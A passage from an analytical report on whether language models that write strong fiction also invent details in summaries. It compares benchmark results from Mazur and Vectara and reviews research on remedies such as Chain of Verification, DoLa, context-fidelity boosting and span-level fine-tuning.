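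Comparing models is therefore a good way to test the simple claim that models that write good stories summarise badly, but a weaker way to test the three explanations.

### Kimi K2

Moonshot's Kimi K2 seems at first to show a clear link between writing good stories and inventing details. Soon after its release in July 2025, it took first place in an earlier version of Lech Mazur's *LLM Creative Story-Writing Benchmark V4*, ahead of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus. Another of Mazur's tests uses questions about things that a document doesn't mention. K2 made up answers to 30.2% of them, compared with 10.9% for GPT-5. One early user liked the many specifics in K2's writing, but complained that it constantly made up facts, especially at the edge of its knowledge.

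K2's summaries were much more reliable. In the August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara's detector flagged only 1.1% of them, one of the lowest rates among more than a hundred models. K2 failed to summarise 10.5% of the documents, but Vectara says it calculated the rates from the 831 documents that every model summarised, so any hard documents K2 skipped were left out of the other models' rates too. K2 also had good results for faithfulness in Moonshot's own report.

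The difference between 30.2% and 1.1% probably has a lot to do with the tasks. A question about something missing from a document implies that there is an answer, and the model has to reject that premise, while a summary can leave the subject out. Moonshot had also trained K2 with a judge that penalised claims the context didn't support, which may have helped more with summaries than with misleading questions. The user's complaint was about what K2 wrote from memory, which is a third kind of task. K2 therefore shows that a model can write excellent stories and readily make up answers, yet still produce mostly faithful summaries.

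### Mazur's tests of stories and made-up answers

In the story benchmark, each model receives a brief with up to ten required elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a tone. One brief included a beacon-tower custodian, a broken crystal prism and "thistle-blown hope", after the collapse of civilisation. The story must be 600 to 800 words long, so a model can't gain much by writing more. Seven language models then mark the story out of 10 on eight questions about craft, including plot, originality and prose, and on how well it uses each required element.

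The score that one judge gives a story is

S = (Σ wᵢ√qᵢ)²

where qᵢ is the mark for question i and wᵢ is its weight. The craft questions share 60% of the weight and the elements share 40%. This formula penalises uneven stories slightly. If half the weight went to questions marked 9 and half to questions marked 4, the story would score 6.25, compared with an ordinary average of 6.5. Mazur averages the scores from the seven judges, and then averages across all of a model's stories.

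The test of made-up answers uses 201 questions about articles too recent for the models to have seen in training. A person confirmed that the articles did not answer any of the questions. Mazur kept only questions for which at least one model had made up an answer. The rates are therefore higher than in ordinary use, and Mazur warns against reading them as typical.

A model could get a perfect score on this test by refusing to answer anything, so Mazur also asks 2,612 difficult questions that the articles do answer and records how often a model gives no answer.

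### Seven models in both tests

Seven models appear under the same name in Mazur's story table from December 2025 and the table of made-up answers from August 2025.

| Model | Story score | Made-up answers | No answer although the text had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.43 | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.22 | 4.0% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, no reasoning | 8.07 | 4.0% | 33.1% |
| Ernie 4.5 | 7.51 | 25.2% | 6.7% |
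| GLM-4.5 | 7.12 | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.03 | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.78 | 28.2% | 16.9% |

Models with higher story scores tended to make up fewer answers (correlation −0.73). Mazur does not publish this figure. It and the other correlations below were calculated for this report.

With only seven models, the correlation is very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.96 to +0.05, so the data don't quite rule out a true correlation of zero. The result also depends heavily on Llama 4 Maverick, which wrote by far the weakest stories and made up the most answers. Without that model, the correlation is −0.56.

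Claude Opus 4.1's rate is low partly because it gave no answer to about a third of the questions it could have answered from the text, compared with only 6.7% for Ernie 4.5. Mazur's overall ranking allows for this by averaging the rates of the two kinds of failure, which gives Opus 4.1 a score of 18.5%, worse than Ernie's 16.0%. The correlation between this average and the story scores is −0.68, but it shrinks to −0.19 without Llama 4 Maverick. Among the other six models, story quality is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles questions about a document overall.

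Requiring the names to match also leaves out two models that would weaken the correlation. The December story table has the September version of Kimi K2, which scored 8.33, and Mistral Medium 3.1, which scored 8.20. The table of made-up answers has slightly earlier versions of both, with rates of 30.2% and 38.1%. Adding K2 to the seven models weakens the correlation from −0.73 to −0.43, and adding Mistral Medium as well weakens it to −0.20. These matches are imperfect, because an update can change how often a model invents things, but they show how much the correlation depends on which models are in both tables.

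So these results don't support the claim that models which write better stories make up more answers, and they only weakly support the opposite claim. They also come from answers to questions, not summaries.

### How far to trust the story scores

All seven judges in Mazur's December table are also competitors in it, or close versions of competitors, and a model might prefer stories that resemble its own. When Mazur removed the judges one at a time, no model moved more than three places. This rules out a large effect from any single judge, but not a preference shared by all seven, such as a preference for ornate prose.

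The judges can disagree sharply about individual stories. They gave one of Llama 4 Maverick's stories marks ranging from 2.53 to 7.98. Averages over many stories are much more stable, but they can still differ from human readers' judgments. In Fein and colleagues' test with Reddit stories, even the best general-purpose judge often disagreed with readers.

The research organisation Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its tracking page, *Lech Mazur Writing*. Epoch stopped updating its figures after the original version, which scored 50 models in August 2025. One difficulty it describes is that Mazur has since replaced marks out of 10 with direct comparisons between pairs of stories. The new ratings depend on which other models are included, so a model's rating can change even if its stories stay the same.

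The ranking seems to have held up reasonably well when the method changed. Six models appear in both the December table and the paired ratings from April 2026, though DeepSeek V3.2 may be a slightly different version. Both rank the six in the same order, from best to worst: GPT-5.2, Mistral Medium 3.1, Mistral Large 3, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. But both methods use language models as judges, so this agreement can't show that people would rank the models the same way.

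A more serious problem for the comparison with invented details is that the story score partly measures how well a model follows a brief. Two-fifths of the score depends on using the required elements, which takes careful reading of the brief. Careful reading would also help a model notice when an article doesn't answer a question. Some of the negative correlation may therefore come from this shared skill, which has little to do with imagination.

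Using only the craft questions may not help much. Marks for craft and for the required elements have a correlation of 0.84, so a story that does well on one usually does well on the other. Mazur takes this as a sign that the judges are measuring something real, but we would also see this correlation if the judges' general impression of each story influenced every mark.

### Vectara's original leaderboard

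Vectara's leaderboard tests summaries directly. For the original version, the company gave each model 1,000 short documents to summarise at temperature 0, mainly news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and told it to use only the text provided. Vectara's own detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), checked whether each summary was consistent with its source.

Eight models in the August 2025 edition also have story scores from Mazur. GPT-5 has two rates because Vectara tested it at high and minimal reasoning effort. Mazur tested it at medium effort.

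| Model | Story score | Summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.43 | 1.4% (high effort), 4.9% (minimal) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.22 | 2.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 8.20 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 8.07 | 4.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 7.12 | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.03 | 2.4% |
| Command A | 6.79 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.78 | 4.6% |

Across the eight models, the correlation between story scores and flagged summaries is +0.07, or almost none, using GPT-5's rate at high effort. For the six that also appear in the table of made-up answers, it is −0.62. The difference comes mainly from Mistral Medium 3.1, which writes good stories and had by far the most flagged summaries. Comparing the models' ranks instead of their exact figures reduces the influence of one extreme value, and gives a correlation of −0.45 for all eight.

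The choice of effort setting for GPT-5 matters just as much. Using GPT-5's rate at minimal effort weakens the correlation across the six models from −0.62 to −0.06. These comparisons therefore can't establish the direction of the relation, let alone its size.

Many differences between models are also small in absolute terms. If a model's rate is based on 831 summaries, 1.4% is about 12 of them and 2.4% is about 20. The detector makes mistakes, and a few in either direction could change a model's rank.

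Of the models in the table, Mistral Medium 3.1 best fits the simple link. Its summaries were also fairly long, averaging 99 words, which gave it more chances to add something. But length alone can't explain its result, because Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 107 words and had a much lower rate, and GPT-5 at high effort averaged 96 words with only 1.4% flagged.

### A harder test of summaries

By late 2025, the leading models' rates on the original leaderboard were too close to distinguish them well, so Vectara replaced it. The new version uses more than 7,700 private articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. The prompt tells the model to use only information in the passage, not to infer anything or draw on its own knowledge, to keep the passage's tone, and to make the summary no longer than 20% of the passage's length.

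The ban on inference is stricter than the definition of faithfulness that most researchers use. A model that followed the prompt literally could not write "400 items" in a summary of the library report. It would have to mention the novels and maps separately.

The detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of completed summaries counted this way. One small invented detail can therefore count as much as several serious ones, and benign additions can count as hallucinations too. If a model declines to summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the model's hallucination rate and separately reports how often the model answered.

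About half of the articles are relatively simple, such as a news feature about the writer's panic attacks. The others are more complex, such as a technical manual explaining how the voltages on a chip's pins determine its start-up sequence. The models hallucinated more on the complex articles, as one would expect if reading errors cause some of the invention. They also tended to hallucinate more on longer articles, but some of that increase could come from having more sentences that might be wrong, because the prompt allows longer summaries for longer articles (up to 6,400 tokens for a 32,000-token article).

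Several of the best storytellers look worse on the harder test. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had rates above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked sixth in Mazur's December table with a story score of 8.22, reached 13.6%. DeepSeek V3.2, with a story score of only 7.16, had a rate close to the lowest, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3%. These results are in the direction the shared-machinery view predicts.

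However, GPT-OSS-120B also had a rate above 10%, and its stories were among the weakest in the December table. Vectara describes GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as models that reason before answering, so reasoning, or the training that goes with it, may explain the high rates better than storytelling does. The comparison of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 pointed to later training as the cause in that case, but did not show which part of that training mattered.

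In a copy of Vectara's figures from May 2026, CodingFleet (2026) lists the rate of flagged summaries as 10.8% for Kimi K2.6, 10.1% for GLM-5 and 9.1% for MiniMax M2.7. In Mazur's paired story ratings from April, GLM-5 has an estimated 56% chance of beating a typical competitor in the pool, while MiniMax M2.7 has only a 14% chance. By this measure GLM-5 was a far better storyteller, but its rate of flagged summaries was just one percentage point higher. Mazur's ratings include Kimi K2.5 but not K2.6, so they don't show how well K2.6 writes stories.

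### Different tests, different rankings

All of Vectara's rates depend on its detector. *FaithBench* showed that automatic detectors often disagree about difficult summaries, and Vectara has since developed a second method, FaithJudge, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents that a search program has supplied.) FaithJudge uses a language model to look for hallucinations in summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data. It gives the model examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other models' responses to the same source. Its results agree with human judgements more closely than those of earlier automatic methods.

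The two methods can rank models very differently. Of twelve models in a published selection from FaithJudge's leaderboard, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 had the third-lowest hallucination rate, 9.8%. On Vectara's original leaderboard, its rate of 7.7% was the highest of the same twelve. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, had a rate of 0.8% on the original leaderboard and 12.5% with FaithJudge. The two leaderboards use different tasks, texts and judges, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But a correlation between hallucination rates and story scores could easily change sign depending on which leaderboard's rates were used.

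Mazur is sceptical of leaderboards in which a model evaluates summaries, and found that this approach produced many errors and different rankings. In Mazur's own test, a person has confirmed that the text doesn't answer the questions, which removes one source of error. But these questions can't replace a test of summaries, because a model can be better at rejecting a misleading question and worse at leaving extra information out of a summary. R1 made up answers to 17.3% of Mazur's questions, compared with 39.1% for the March 2025 version of V3, but Vectara's detector flagged 14.3% of R1's summaries and 8.0% of those by the same version of V3.

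The University of Hong Kong (HKU) has scored models separately for factuality and faithfulness. OpenAI's o3 scored 49 for factuality but 100 for faithfulness, while GPT-4o scored 53 and 80. GPT-5 also scored 100 for faithfulness. Vectara's original leaderboard ranks o3 below GPT-4o on faithfulness, with 6.8% of o3's summaries flagged and 1.5% of GPT-4o's. Tests meant to measure the same property can therefore rank models differently.

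Google's FACTS benchmark also separates what it calls grounding, the ability to summarise or answer questions about a supplied document accurately, from three other aspects of factual accuracy. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, even the best models get about one fact in three wrong across the whole benchmark. That overall figure is a poor measure of how accurately models summarise, since a model can do well on one part and badly on another.

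### Guessing from memory

Some published hallucination rates come from tests that don't give the model a document. One is AA-Omniscience, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals. This removes the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in most tests. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate". To calculate it, the company takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and finds the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

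A high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other ten, which is a hallucination rate of 60%. A model that answers only 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the rest gives the same number of wrong answers, but its rate is 12%.

These rates also don't show which models would add details to a summary. They measure whether a model admits that it can't recall a fact, whereas a summariser is given the facts and has to add nothing to them. A model's results can differ widely between tests of invention, as Kimi K2's do.

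### Why comparing models can't settle what happens inside one

Suppose that a model's story score and its rate of invented details depend on two things: its general ability, G, and how strongly it leans towards storytelling, W. As a simple made-up example, let

story score = 4 + G + W

invented details = 20 − 5G + 3W

where the second result is a percentage of summaries. General ability improves stories and reduces invention, while leaning towards storytelling increases both.

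| Model | G | W | Story score | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1 | 0 | 5 | 15% |
| Weaker model, leaning towards stories | 1 | 1 | 6 | 18% |
| Stronger model | 3 | 0 | 7 | 5% |
| Stronger model, leaning towards stories | 3 | 1 | 8 | 8% |

Making either model lean towards storytelling raises its invention rate by three percentage points, as the shared-machinery view predicts. But the stronger model writes better stories and invents less than the weaker one in every case, so story quality and invention are negatively correlated overall. Someone who saw only the last two columns might conclude that there was no trade-off.

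Researchers can try to correct for this by removing the part of the correlation that general ability explains. If r(S,I) is the correlation between story scores and invention, and r(S,G) and r(I,G) are their correlations with general ability, the corrected figure is

[r(S,I) − r(S,G) × r(I,G)] / √[(1 − r(S,G)²)(1 − r(I,G)²)]

For the seven models in both of Mazur's tables, the correlation between story scores and made-up answers, r(S,I), is −0.73. After correcting for general ability, this could mean that storytelling and invention are practically unrelated, or that better storytellers invent more than equally able models. If ability had a correlation of 0.85 with story scores and −0.85 with made-up answers, the corrected correlation would be about −0.03. If those correlations were 0.9 and −0.9, it would be +0.42.

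Controlling for general ability made a large difference in Tang and colleagues' study of 79 models. With seven models, a figure corrected in this way would be too imprecise to be worth calculating. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with reasonable reliability takes about 85 models. It takes more if many come from the same few developers, because models that share training data and methods aren't independent examples.

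A better comparison would use the same version and settings of each model for both tasks. People would judge the stories and, in the summaries, mark invented details, benign additions and contradictions separately. This could still only show whether models that write good stories tend to write unfaithful summaries. To find out whether making a model more creative also makes it less faithful, researchers have to change the model and measure its summaries before and after.

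## Can invention be reduced without harming creative writing?

If the same parts of a model produce both stories and invented details, weakening those parts should make its summaries more faithful but its stories duller. If the invented details come from rewards for detail or from poor reading comprehension, a developer should be able to remove them without harming the stories. Better comprehension might even improve the stories, since storytelling also depends on it.

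To find out whether invention and creativity share mechanisms, researchers have to keep the remedy for invention in place while the model does creative work. A program that checks finished summaries, or that runs only when there is a document to summarise, can't test this because it will leave the model's stories unchanged whether or not the mechanisms are shared.

### Three remedies tested on creative work

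Banerjee and colleagues examined this question in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* They expected remedies for hallucination to suppress creativity, because hallucination and creativity can both involve unusual associations. They chose three methods that other researchers had introduced to make models more accurate.

Chain of Verification makes the model check its own draft:

1. The model drafts an answer.
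2. It writes questions that would test the draft.
3. It answers those questions and recommends changes.
4. It writes a final answer that takes the recommendations into account.

With the library summary, the model might ask who pumped out the basement, find nothing about it in the report and delete the firefighters.

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, changes how the model chooses each word. A program finds the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from those of the last layer, and subtracts one set of scores from the other:

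s′(w) = s_last(w) − s_early(w)

The idea is that a word whose score rises through the layers is more reliable than one that scored well from the start. Suppose the model is completing "The capital of Australia is", and the last layer gives "Canberra" a score of 3 and "Sydney" 2.5. If an earlier layer gave them 1 and 2, subtracting the earlier scores leaves 2 and 0.5. With only these two options, the probability of "Canberra" rises from 62% to 82%.

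Retrieval adds outside documents to the prompt. In this study, a search program looked through coding tutorials, documentation and existing programs, and supplied the three most relevant passages for each task. Retrieval is less useful for summarising because the model already has the source, and extra documents could encourage benign additions.

The study distinguishes convergent creativity (solving a problem correctly within its constraints) from divergent creativity (producing different ideas) and measures both with two benchmarks.

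NeoCoder has 199 competitive programming problems, each with about 30 correct solutions by people. The model tries to solve each problem repeatedly, with more techniques banned each time, up to five. Convergent creativity is the share of its programs that work and use no banned techniques. Divergent creativity is the share of techniques in a program that none of the human solutions use, averaged over all the programs. If a program uses five techniques and one is new, its divergent score is 20%, even if the program doesn't work.

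CS4 is the test that Glazer and colleagues also used, in which the model revises a story to meet a list of constraints. Convergent creativity is the story's coherence, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by the share of constraints it meets. Divergent creativity is

(distinct pairs / all pairs) × (distinct triples / all triples) × (distinct quadruples / all quadruples)

where a pair is two consecutive words, and so on. A story in which 95% of the pairs, 98% of the triples and 99% of the quadruples are distinct scores about 0.92. This measures how little the wording repeats itself, which is a narrow sense of creativity. A story with a wonderful plot and a refrain would lose marks.

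Banerjee and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Qwen-Coder 7B and Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters on the programming problems. Only Mistral and the two smaller Llama models wrote stories. The table shows the change in divergent creativity relative to the same model without the remedy.

| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Llama 1B up to +12.5%; Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder +2% to +4%; Mistral −3% to +2% | Llama 1B and 8B about +5% to +8%; Mistral about +2% |
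| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5%, with a single rise to about +3% for Mistral | Llama 1B down to about −8%; Llama 8B and Mistral about −3% to −2% |
| Retrieval | Between −5% and +3%, with no consistent direction | Not tested |

Convergent creativity hardly changed with any of the methods. Retrieval may have made little difference because it found little useful material. The programming problems are written as short narratives, while the search program searched tutorials and documentation.

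The results for Chain of Verification suggest that not every remedy reduces creativity. Good stories and invented details could still come from the same mechanism, because the method doesn't change how the model generates text. The model invents as freely as before when it drafts, then checks what it has written, much as Bown describes people generating ideas and evaluating them later. DoLa changes how the model chooses words, and it did reduce divergent creativity. In that respect it resembles steering a model away from creativity, which made the models in Glazer and colleagues' experiment more accurate and their stories less surprising.

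DoLa's losses were small, however. On the programming problems, three of the five models lost 1% or less, averaged over three runs at a temperature of 1, which is too little to support a strong conclusion. The losses were larger on the stories, where a method can lower the score just by making a model repeat phrases.

To find out why DoLa reduced creativity, Banerjee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's attention heads whether its program would be divergently creative. Heads in the early layers predicted this best, and DoLa subtracts the predictions of an early layer. The researchers then did roughly the reverse of DoLa, amplifying the five layers most associated with creativity and suppressing the five least associated. Divergent creativity rose in Llama and Qwen-Coder, and convergent creativity did not fall. The researchers had to identify the layers separately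 for each model, because classifiers trained on Llama's output gave poor results with the others.

If creativity and hallucination share machinery, this amplification should also make a model hallucinate more. The study didn't test this prediction. It measured the models' creativity but not their hallucination, so it doesn't show how much accuracy DoLa gained while reducing creativity, or whether Chain of Verification made these models more accurate at all. It also didn't score any summaries.

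The gain from Chain of Verification may also have little to do with verification. A story has no source, so the model can only check it against the constraints and the story itself. The wording may instead have become more varied because of the extra round of revision. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that asking questions led the models to explore more options, but they did not test the steps separately. Comparing the method with a model that simply rewrites its draft once would help settle this.

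### Favouring words from the source

Other remedies deal directly with summaries. Context-Fidelity Boosting, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, raises the score of every word that appears in the source:

s′(w) = s(w) + Δ(w) if w is in the source

s′(w) = s(w) otherwise

In the simplest version, the boost Δ is the same for every source word. A second version adapts it to the document:

Δ = Δ_min + (Δ_max − Δ_min) × D

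where D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the document changes the model's predictions for the next word. If Δ_min is 1, Δ_max is 3 and D is 0.5, the boost is 2. The most detailed version also gives more of the boost to source words that the model is attending to, or that are close in meaning to the rest of the source.

In the earlier example where copying from the library report partly failed, "weeks", "months" and "days" had scores of 1.5, 2 and 1, so "months" was the most likely word. Only "weeks" is in the report, so only "weeks" gets a boost. A boost of 2 raises its score to 3.5 and its probability from 31% to 77%, which probably prevents the contradiction.

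However, the boost favors words from the source even when they form a false statement. For example, "The water damaged 100 novels" uses only words from the report, but the report lists 300 novels and 100 maps. The boost helps the correct inference "400 items" less, because "400" isn't in the source.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on news summaries with three open models. They measured factual consistency with an automatic metric called FactKB. On XSum, with Llama-3-8B, the version that adapts to the document scored 66.9 and the best rival method scored 51.9. The gap was much smaller on CNN/DailyMail, another news dataset, at 97.2 against 94.6. Three annotators also rated the outputs of the most detailed version and two rivals on 200 examples, half summaries of news articles and half answers to questions. The most detailed version averaged 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared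 with 4.03 and 3.82 for the rivals, and its fluency ratings were similar to theirs.

The other methods also change how a model chooses words, so these figures show that boosting often beats them but don't measure how much it improves on ordinary decoding. One example does include that comparison. Given a passage that said the Great Wall of China was 21,196 kilometres long, the model with ordinary decoding answered with the older estimate of 8,850 kilometres, and with boosting it gave the passage's figure.

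That example makes the method look better than it is. It generally did badly when the source contradicted what a model had learned. On questions whose passages contained a swapped answer, the version that adapts to the document got 34.9% right with Llama-3-8B, while a rival method that weakens whatever the model would have said without the passage got 86.5%. A model using the adaptive version might therefore still "correct" a newspaper's wrong height for Mont Blanc in a summary. The method also needs access to the model's scores, so people who use a closed model through a chat window can't apply it.

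Zhang and colleagues tested summaries and answers but not stories. This hardly matters in ordinary use, because the program can switch the boost off when someone asks for a story, and the model then writes exactly as before. Testing stories with the boost left on would reveal more. If a story based on a short brief became dull, the cause could be its limited vocabulary, so researchers would also have to boost an unrelated set of words for comparison.

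### Training on marked errors

Fine-tuning changes the model, so it is riskier for story writing. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models on both faithful and unfaithful summaries, and marked which words in the unfaithful ones were wrong. Usually only a few words in a summary are wrong, and penalizing the whole summary would also penalize the correct parts.

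Four small open models summarised news articles and dialogues, producing 111,897 training summaries, and GPT-4o marked the passages inconsistent with the source. It judged 64% to 83% of the weakest model's summaries unfaithful, depending on the collection, and 17% to 30% of the strongest model's.

All three of their training methods raise the probability of faithful summaries. They differ in how they use the marked words. If p is the probability that the model gives to a marked word, two of the methods try to make these quantities as small as possible:

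gradient ascent: ε log p

unlikelihood training: −ε log(1 − p)

Here ε is the weight given to errors. Both quantities shrink as p falls, but log p has no lower limit, so gradient ascent keeps lowering the word's score even after the word has become very unlikely. When p is 0.01, gradient ascent lowers the score at 99% of full strength, and unlikelihood training at only 1%. This may explain why unlikelihood training worked with an ε as high as 0.7, while gradient ascent worked only with an ε of 0.01 and could otherwise leave a model unable to write coherent text.

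Task vector negation works on the parameters directly:

θ = θ₀ + (1 − ε)τ₊ − ετ₋

where θ₀ is the original set of parameters, τ₊ is the change that comes from fine-tuning on faithful summaries and τ₋ is the change that comes from fine-tuning on unfaithful ones. The model learns to make more errors, and the researchers then subtract what it learned.

The table shows scores for faithfulness on summaries of dialogues. GPT-4o gave the scores, which are out of 5.

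| Model | Faithful examples only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood training | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

The gains are modest, but they come on top of ordinary fine-tuning on faithful summaries. In one dialogue, Pam asks Robert to pick up balloons, and he asks her to text him the shop's address. A model trained only on faithful examples wrote that Robert would provide the address. A model given unlikelihood training correctly wrote that he asked for it. A model modified by task vector negation wrote that Pam wanted help with shopping, cooking and cleaning, which she had planned to do herself.

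GPT-4o marked the training errors and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what GPT-4o flags. AlignScore, a separate automatic checker, also gave higher scores after all three kinds of training. BARTScore mostly gave lower ones, but Huang and colleagues suspect this metric doesn't suit models trained to make certain words less probable.

They did not test creative writing, which is a serious gap for this remedy because Wu and colleagues' experiments showed how easily fine-tuning for one kind of task can damage performance on another. A developer could avoid such damage by loading the remedy's added parameters only for summaries, since its training adjusted only this comparatively small set and left the original parameters unchanged.

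Task vector negation would also be a good test of the explanations. If unfaithful summaries and stories rely on the same mechanisms, subtracting τ₋ should make the model's stories duller. Subtracting the weight change produced by unrelated fine-tuning, such as training on faulty arithmetic, would show how much of the effect comes from general damage to the model.

### Choosing sentences from several drafts

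Wang and colleagues leave the model as it is and choose among the sentences it writes. The model summarises a document several times, and a program pools the sentences from all the drafts. It scores each sentence for how well it covers the main points and for how likely it is that the source supports it, then looks for the set with the highest total

Σ uᵢ − α Σ Rᵢⱼ

where uᵢ combines the two scores for sentence i, Rᵢⱼ is the overlap between sentences i and j, and α is the penalty for repetition. It puts the chosen sentences in the order of the source and does not rewrite them.

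Suppose the drafts of the library summary contain these sentences. The two about damage have an overlap of 0.7, the others have none, and α is 1.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| A burst pipe damaged 400 items at the library. | 0.90 |
| Water damaged novels and maps at the library. | 0.80 |
| The librarian expects to reopen in two weeks. | 0.70 |
| Firefighters pumped out the basement. | 0.35 |

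With room for two sentences, the program picks the ones about the burst pipe and the reopening, for a total of 1.6. With room for three, it also picks the sentence about the firefighters, which adds 0.35, while the second sentence about damage would add only 0.1 after the penalty. The selector that Wang and colleagues mainly tested uses a different formula to discourage repetition, but it also fills all the available places if it can. A summary with a fixed number of sentences can therefore have the same problem as a model that tries to write a full answer from a short source.

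On average, the selection helped considerably. When Llama-3-8B summarised sets of related news articles, its score on MiniCheck, which automatically checks whether the source supports a summary, rose from 60.5 to 83.2. On difficult passages from *FaithBench*, it rose from 47.5 to 73.3. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the program selects sentences using automatic scores related to those used to measure the result. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of summaries, people preferred the selected version 61 times and the ordinary one 26 times. They rated the selected summaries higher for consistency with the source (4.47 against 4.03 out of 5) and slightly lower for coherence (4.36 against 4.42).

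Nobody measured creative writing here either. The method leaves the model unchanged, so it can't have affected the model's ability to write stories, but it would work badly for stories. Sentences from different drafts of a news summary usually describe the same events, whereas a lighthouse keeper who loses a hand in one draft of a story might drown in another.

### Better prompts

Users can change a prompt without any access to the model. Tortus AI, which makes software for writing up medical consultations, tested such changes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 experiments in which GPT-4 wrote notes from the same 25 consultation transcripts. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change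 the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Across all the experiments, 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) contained hallucinations. Doctors classified 43% of these as fabrications and 30% as negations, such as a note that contradicts what the doctor told the patient. Hallucinations were less common than omissions but more often major (44% compared with 17%).

The study's best-known comparison is between two prompts that both told GPT-4 not to add anything that wasn't in the transcript. The revised prompt also used a different template, told the model to leave out sections with no information, and allowed it to write "unknown" for the status of a problem. Major hallucinations fell from four to one, and major omissions from 24 to 10.

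A fall from four errors to one is weak evidence, because five errors would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time if the prompts were equally good. The fall in omissions is more convincing, and the same pattern appeared when the team revised prompts for structured records. Major omissions dropped from 61 to none, but total hallucinations fell only from four to three, so better prompts mainly helped GPT-4 include important information.

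The revised prompt also created a risk by requiring every note to record whether the patient had drug allergies. If nobody mentioned allergies in the consultation, a model could meet this requirement by writing that the patient had none.

Extracting facts before writing can increase invention, although it might be expected to keep a model close to its source. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of short facts from the transcript and then write the note from the list, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, minor ones from 5 to 29, and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with the less successful of the two prompts above. A list of isolated facts may lose who said what and in what connection, so that the model has to guess when it joins them up again. This result fits the view that invented details come from errors in reading and compressing, because the extra step added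 another round of compression without asking for more colourful writing.

Asgari and colleagues had no reason to test creative writing, because a prompt applies only to the request that contains it. Telling a model not to add details to a medical note does not affect the stories it writes in later requests.

### Rules for fiction and for sincere statements

Users can ask for invention or forbid it in a prompt, so developers could train a model to recognise when invention is welcome. They might then not need to reduce its capacity to invent. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published relevant guidance.

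*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Its honesty standards apply to sincere assertions, in which Claude puts something forward as true. They don't apply to performative assertions, which both sides know are not a direct expression of Claude's own views. Its examples include brainstorming, writing a persuasive essay and playing a role at the user's request, and a short story clearly qualifies too. A summary doesn't qualify, because the reader takes it as a report. Anthropic lists summaries, along with essays and code, among the things it doesn't want Claude to make deceptive.

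The distinction also applies when a user asks for a lively summary of a dull report. If the user doesn't know that Claude made up the firefighters, the sentence about them is not performative, even if the user wanted a colourful summary.

Harmless additions, such as calling Whitby a seaside town when the document doesn't, are harder to prevent. Anthropic wants Claude to assert only what it believes, but Claude may well believe this one. Anthropic also wants Claude to volunteer information that the user would probably welcome, which could encourage such additions. The requirement to assert only what it believes does rule them out if each sentence of a summary counts as a statement about what the document says, because the addition is then false. Claude could still give the extra fact separately and say that it comes from elsewhere.

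OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises the company's guidance around five values, including honesty and "faithfulness to human intent". Faithfulness here means serving what people are trying to achieve, not agreement with a source text. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is unsure of. A new part of the guidance explains how a model should use context to work out what people want. Whether a user asks for a ghost story or a summary, for example, is good evidence of whether they want invented details.

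These documents describe what the companies want, but a model can fall short of it, even when a prompt explicitly tells it to stick to the source. GPT-4 sometimes added to the medical notes although its prompts forbade this, and Vectara's detector flagged more than a tenth of the summaries by several leading models that had received a similar instruction. It is uncertain how much such an instruction helps, because comparing two prompts that both contain it can't show what would happen without it.

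### Checks that a reader can make

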